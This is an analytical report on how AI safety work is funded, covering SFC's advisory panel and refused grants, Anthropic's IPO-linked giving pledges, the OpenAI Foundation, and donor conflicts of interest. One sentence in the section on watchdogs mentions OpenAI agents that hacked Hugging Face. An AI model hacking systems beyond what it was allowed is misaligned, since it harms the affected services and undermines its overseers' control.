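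SFC initially told Speculators and evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. In September it said this had been a miscommunication caused by "internal confusion", and that the panel only gives advice and has no formal role in the S-process. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake.

The correction appeared on 9 September, three weeks before SFF published its results. By then, an evaluator who believed in the veto might already have given up on a proposal the panel disliked. SFC also showed Speculators and evaluators how many panel members were for and against a proposal, so the panel could influence them even without a veto.

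Four of the nine members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them applied in the same round, and SFF recommended up to $492,000 for the Center for AI Safety, up to $875,000 for FAR.AI and $1,039,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. Andrew Critch, one of SFC's two board members, works part-time at the Berkeley centre.

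Only SFC's staff and the funders can see what each organisation said. This lets panel members speak frankly about weak or dangerous proposals, but it would also let them criticise a competitor without the competitor finding out. Nothing published suggests that any member did this. SFC could reduce the risk by keeping current applicants off the panel, but in a field this small it might then struggle to find nine well-informed organisations.

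### Grants that SFF did not make

In his September update, Ashkie admitted that SFC had not processed some grants that evaluators recommended. He also acknowledged confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

SFC's account of the panel omits the number of grants the panel blocked. At the round's average of $549,000, the 30–35 disputed proposals would have been worth $16 million to $19 million, more than a quarter of the round. That probably overstates the amount at stake, since many of the proposals might not have won a grant anyway.

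According to Manifund's summary of its reasons, SFC refuses to work with anyone who promotes violence and won't support projects that are likely to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

The rule about coarse discourse is much harder to apply than the rule about violence, which few applicants would dispute. A video accusing AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, for example, might seem inflammatory to one reader and accurate to another. A communications group can't tell in advance which reader will decide, and it may have spent months on its application by the time it finds out.

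The refusals also weaken the main attraction of the S-process. A single enthusiastic evaluator can still win money for an unusual project, but only if SFC doesn't object. SFC has a reasonable claim to some veto power, because it takes responsibility for the grants it helps to make, whereas evaluators leave when the round ends. But it could have told applicants in advance which kinds of work it would refuse.

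SFF was more open about withdrawing its recommendation for John Wentworth. It named him and said the reason was public statements of his that had come to its attention after it published the results. It cited no fault in his alignment research. Other applicants could conclude that what they say in public may lose them a grant even after SFF has announced it.

SFC expects to refuse more AI grants, and to consult the panel more often, if AI causes more chaos. CAIP's strategy was to build relationships in Congress and have a bill ready for the political opening that an AI disaster might create. Under SFC's policy, a group with that strategy might find it hardest to get money just when the opening came.

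### Political attacks on donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from harms AI was already causing to speculative dangers. Congress has long used fellows funded by outside organisations, partly because it has few technical experts of its own, but the story made Open Philanthropy's funding part of the debate about AI policy.

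A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their funders had been effective because it raised the risk for prominent donors who supported federal policy work. The commenter didn't know whether this had influenced any of CAIP's funders. Green-Lowe himself believed that coverage was improving when CAIP lost its funding, with reporters writing less about who funded the movement and more about its proposals.

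Litigation can expose donors too. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. It asked about their funding and any connection with Musk, arguing that it was entitled to know whether a competitor was behind its critics. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and the groups accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate them.

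A subpoena of this kind can hurt a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide, because it has to pay lawyers or find some who will work for free. It also weakens one of the attractions of a 501(c)(4), which is that the organisation doesn't normally disclose its donors' names publicly, because a company's lawyers may ask for the list.

Some funders changed their behaviour around this time. SFF announced its limit on 501(c)(4) grants in spring 2025, and Open Philanthropy cited political sensitivities when it refused CAIP. Both decisions came after the Politico story and before the subpoenas became public that autumn. This timing fits the theory that bad publicity made donors cautious, but doesn't prove it. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CAIP itself, and the tax rules would have made 501(c)(4) grants awkward in any case.

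Funding also continued after the subpoenas. In 2026, besides the money for PauseAI, SFF recommended more than $1 million for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, including a matching pledge. Whether any individual donor gave less because of the subpoenas isn't publicly known.

### What is known about self-censorship

The best-documented examples come from the funders' side and include the chilling effect that Moskovitz acknowledged on Open Philanthropy's staff, SFF's suggestion that an evaluator hold back a criticism, and SFF's decision on Wentworth.

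This evidence does not by itself show that grantees now soften their warnings about AI to keep their funding. Another commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal complained that AI safety lobbyists tend never to say what they mean, so that they can "get in the right rooms". Even if that is true, the lobbyists may be trying to please congressional staff more than donors. Both audiences reward moderate language, so a group's language alone can't show which audience it was trying to please.

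CAIP is a poor test of the theory. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk and lost its funding, but Open Philanthropy gave other reasons, and one skeptic of CAIP wanted it to be blunter. PauseAI Global is clearer evidence against the theory, because it demands a halt to the most powerful AI and two of the field's largest donors funded the group in 2026. Still, one well-funded radical group doesn't show that others feel free to speak.

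A confidential survey could provide better evidence, but it would need to ask policy and communications groups about specific decisions, such as whether they had delayed a publication, dropped a criticism or avoided an ally because of a funder, and what share of their income that funder provided. If dependence causes the silence, groups with one dominant funder should report more of these decisions than groups with several funders. A funder shouldn't run the survey, because the groups with the most to report would be the least likely to answer honestly.

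## Money from AI companies, their founders and their staff

AI safety groups may soon have many more potential donors. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders and about half of its staff have promised to give away some of their stock, and even a small part of the pledged stock could end the field's reliance on Moskovitz and Tallinn. But the new donors' wealth comes from the companies that many of these groups test, criticise or want to regulate.

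### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third day of trading.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their stake. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same shares at the price of the company's latest private funding round. The higher share price added more than $30 billion to the pledge's value in a month.

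Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Any founder can legally change their mind, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. A lockup also prevents them from selling shares for up to a year after a listing, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That stake was worth about $70 billion at the listing price. News coverage in October, including Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), valued it at $100 billion on the assumption that the company would list at $2 trillion. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first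 add to the fund at $124.50 a share.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares haven't left Anthropic's control. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum percentage of its assets every year and file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities but hasn't announced a timetable for spending the money.

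The company matches staff pledges, adding three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. That is $2.30 for each dollar pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from longer-serving employees.

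Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Their lockup lasts up to 180 days, so it would end in mid-May, or earlier if the company publishes its first-quarter results in time. Many of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities.

### Pledged, given and aimed at AI safety

The table values Anthropic's shares at the listing price.

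| Source | Promised or held | Given so far | Known to be for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | no figure | no figure |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | none announced | none announced |
| Anthropic's staff, with the match | about $66 billion | no figure | no figure |
| Anthropic's other charitable commitments | $400 million | no figure | none |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 | more than $130 million, being finalised in June 2026 |

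The $400 million consists of $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first grants from the Bay Area money went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar organisations.

Anthropic's spending closest to AI safety is political. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than SFF distributed to all causes in 2025, but the money does not fund research labs or training courses.

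The Public Benefit Fund may not do much for AI safety organisations either. Anthropic says it will keep its own safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The only use it suggests is dealing with AI's effects on the labour market.

Staff are a better prospect for independent AI safety groups. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, and each can decide separately, so a group the founders dislike could still get donations from a few engineers. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) found charities in both areas preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to expand its supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. It could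 probably use several billion dollars more easily than AI safety, which is expected to receive $1.85 billion in 2026.

A charity planning its 2027 budget should therefore count on very little of this money. Gifts from staff could start arriving around the middle of the year, and most of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of $167 billion makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

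The OpenAI Foundation gave $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, only about 0.025% of what it held at the end of the year. Its grantmaking has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report from early December, puts the grants approved over the previous eight months at $1 billion, up from just over $750 million in late September. Several hundred million dollars of the $1 billion has been paid out.

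The OpenAI Foundation's website lists AI resilience as one of its three priority programmes. By 1 November the foundation still hadn't listed the $130 million or more in resilience grants that it was finalising in June, and the December coverage of its finances names no recipients. If the whole $130 million is part of the $1 billion, resilience received 13% of the money. The share for AI safety as other funders define it would be smaller, because resilience also covers subjects such as biological threats.

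The foundation has been much quicker to announce grants in other areas. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The foundation has also named the community nonprofits that share $50 million, and it has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

Staffing may explain part of the delay. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience team, and Manifund found only three publicly named members. The foundation described the team as "still small" in August and was still advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety in November. The foundation also has no application process for AI safety work, so groups that want a grant have to know someone or wait for a call.

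### Forecasts of $37–40 billion a year

Two forecasts of the new giving have spread widely. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the value of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. In September Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving put the figure at about $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's number is a model projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic's listing meets only one of these two requirements.

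Both forecasts also depend on donors keeping non-binding promises fairly quickly. At the listing price, Anthropic's three promises come to about $248 billion, or about $415 billion with the OpenAI Foundation's holdings. Giving $37–40 billion a year would require spending 9–10% of that total annually. The OpenAI Foundation's recent approvals amount to about 0.9% a year, a tenth of the necessary rate. The forecasts probably include other donors, such as OpenAI's staff and investors, so the required rate may be lower than 9%, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.9%.

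Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier ones because many of them believe the technology is both extremely dangerous and very promising. Adam Nash also expects them to give quickly, though his donor-advised fund company, Daffy, is an Anthropic partner and would gain from the donations.

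Even if the forecasts are right, AI safety's share of the money is very uncertain. In 2025 Americans gave $617 billion to charity, and Manifund's total for AI safety was less than 0.1% of that. The same share of $37 billion would be about $34 million a year, less than Coefficient gave Resolution and Epoch AI in a single round of awards. If donors gave 5%, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, doubling its expected funding for 2026. Donors who work on AI will surely give a larger share to AI safety than the average American does, but nobody has good evidence on how much larger.

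### Grants from the companies themselves

AI companies already pay for some outside safety research. The sums are small compared with these promises, and the companies usually share the cost with governments or foundations.

Four AI companies and several philanthropic donors paid for the AI Safety Fund. After an initial group of grants, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research, for tools that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology, for work on biological threats.

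At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, took over. The fund no longer had an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. It now appears to be winding down. It announced no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026, and the Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund's original $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so few organisations will notice the loss.

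The Alignment Project, a research programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, is larger and puts a public body between the companies and the researchers. Its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, as well as OpenAI, whose £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The other companies' contributions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether AI companies pay for a quarter of the programme or most of it. Researchers with these grants don't have to please any single company, but the institute also tests some of the companies' models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

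In 2026, Google DeepMind and four other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, jointly offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Single awards could be up to $1 million.

Nvidia's $250 million promise to British researchers is nominally much larger, but it consists of computing power, which helps a lab with expensive experiments but is no use to a think tank. Nvidia also sets the value of the gift itself, and the real cost to the company may be lower.

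Company programmes can also carry commercial terms. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, offers $5 million for safety research. Small startups can apply only if they don't sell training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors and may also exclude some good research.

### Older donors with Anthropic shares

AI safety funding was tied to Anthropic's success long before the listing, because several of the field's donors had invested in the company. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which Manifund identifies as an earlier name of Macroscopic, took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues led the next round, in 2022, and FTX's creditors later benefited from that stake.

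Coefficient, SFF and Macroscopic together account for 63% of the money that Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is in OpenAI shares, brings the figure to 76%. All four funders have some link to the value of an AI company.

Those percentages overstate the danger. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, other donors supply part of Coefficient's money, and it is unclear how much Tallinn and Macroscopic still hold of their early stakes. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They haven't named the nonprofit. If it pays for AI safety work, that work still depends on Anthropic's share price.

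### If AI shares fell by half

Suppose a group takes in and spends $5 million a year and has $1.5 million in savings. Donors whose wealth is all in AI shares provide 60% of its income, or $3 million. If those shares lose half their value, the effect on the group depends on how the donors react.

| What the donors do | Change in income | How long savings last |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same share of their reduced wealth | −30% | 12 months |
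| The same, but only half their wealth was in AI shares | −15% | 24 months |
| Stop giving until the price recovers | −60% | 6 months |
| Give the same share, while all other donors cut their gifts by a fifth | −38% | about 9 months |
| Give the same share, and half the group's savings were in AI shares | −30% | 9 months |
| Honour a multi-year grant fixed in dollars | none until the grant ends | not needed until then |

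In the first row, the donors' gifts fall from $3 million to $1.5 million, so the group is short by $125,000 a month. It could survive that for a year, which would give Coefficient or SFF time to consider an application. If the donors stop giving altogether, the group has six months, and many other groups will be applying to the same funders.

A charity's best protection is a promise in dollars from someone who has already sold enough shares to pay it. Anthropic's staff can't make such a promise yet because of the lockup. If an employee with a three-to-one match promises a charity 10,000 shares, the charity can expect 40,000, worth about $3.5 million at the price on 23 November. The price could halve before the lockup ends, which would halve the value of the gift, so it would be unwise to hire anyone on the strength of the promise.

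How much the largest donors give depends more on their willingness than on share prices. If share prices halved, the founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion, about 30 times the field's expected funding for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation could lose half its assets and still repeat its latest $1 billion of grants by spending 1.2% of what was left. Neither would have to cut AI safety grants, though a donor who had just lost $50 billion on paper might be less willing to give. A crash would do more to reduce gifts from ordinary employees, who may need the money for a house or after losing their jobs.

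Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and uses Redwood as the example because Coefficient funds it. The argument fits future funding better than Redwood's present grant, because Coefficient was able to make that grant before either company had gone public. It will also fit Redwood if Anthropic's staff and founders become Redwood's main supporters.

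### Watchdogs paid by those they watch

Redwood's conclusions about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face would be less believable if OpenAI's staff had paid Redwood's salaries, even if the conclusions were correct. The same would be true of a group with such funding that rates AI companies' safety practices or lobbies for rules that would slow those companies down.

The conflict can be large even if no one acts badly. If a new law reduced Anthropic's share price by 5%, the founders' pledge would lose $5.6 billion, three times what the whole field expects to receive in 2026. A think tank that proposed the law would be asking its donors to accept a loss, and some would. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action shows that the company will fund advocacy for AI safeguards, although a company may also favour rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it.

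Giving shares away doesn't remove a founder's interest in the company. The seven founders will together control 50.1% of most shareholder votes through a special share. Each keeps a say in how to use it as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing, so a founder could give away 98% of them and still help to run Anthropic. (A separate trust has the power to appoint most of the board.)

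Money from ordinary employees carries less influence. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, they disagree with one another, and a $20,000 gift from an engineer gives the company little hold over a charity. But when an employee on the higher matching rate gives $20,000, the company adds $60,000 in shares, so three-quarters of the total comes from the company. A charity that accepts donations from staff but not from the company would have to decide what to do with the matching money.

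A policy group that briefs Republican offices could also lose access to some of them by taking Anthropic money, much as it could by taking money from a liberal foundation. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, has attacked the moral views of people at Anthropic, citing a 2010 blog post by chief executive Dario Amodei about how to compare the deaths of adults and infants.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

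Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, has the strictest rule among the main funders. It will forgo a lot of money if Anthropic's staff give as much as people hope. A ban on employees' money doesn't cover outside investors or founders who have resigned, yet an investor with $100 million of Anthropic's shares has a greater stake in its success than most of its engineers. Astralis could close both gaps by asking donors what they own, and it may already do so under its gift acceptance policy.

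By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures give their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to have given up shares worth several hundred million dollars under this rule by the end of 2027. This is a real sacrifice, but the rule is only a default, so exceptions are possible, and it doesn't cover the wealth of the other donors Coefficient advises, some of whom may own far more AI stock than Coefficient ever will.

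Anthropic says it will not use the shares in its fund for lobbying or political giving, but it can still pay for both from its ordinary income.

METR, which tests AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment helps protect it from the suspicion that companies are buying favourable findings. But it still needs their cooperation, and a company that dislikes a report could withdraw access and make the next test harder. Apollo Research has been less strict, since it accepted a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the companies helped to fund.

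A different approach is to accept the money on terms that protect the results. OpenAI promised $2 million in November 2026 for a research network on AI and children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Terms like these stop a company from suppressing a bad result, but it can still choose not to fund the same researchers again, and researchers know this when they decide what to study next.

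Groups could also publish the percentage of their income that comes from people and foundations with large holdings in each company they assess. Readers could then judge a report on Anthropic differently if Anthropic shareholders had paid for most of it. Donor-advised funds would make this percentage difficult to calculate, because a charity that receives a cheque from one may never learn whose shares paid for it.
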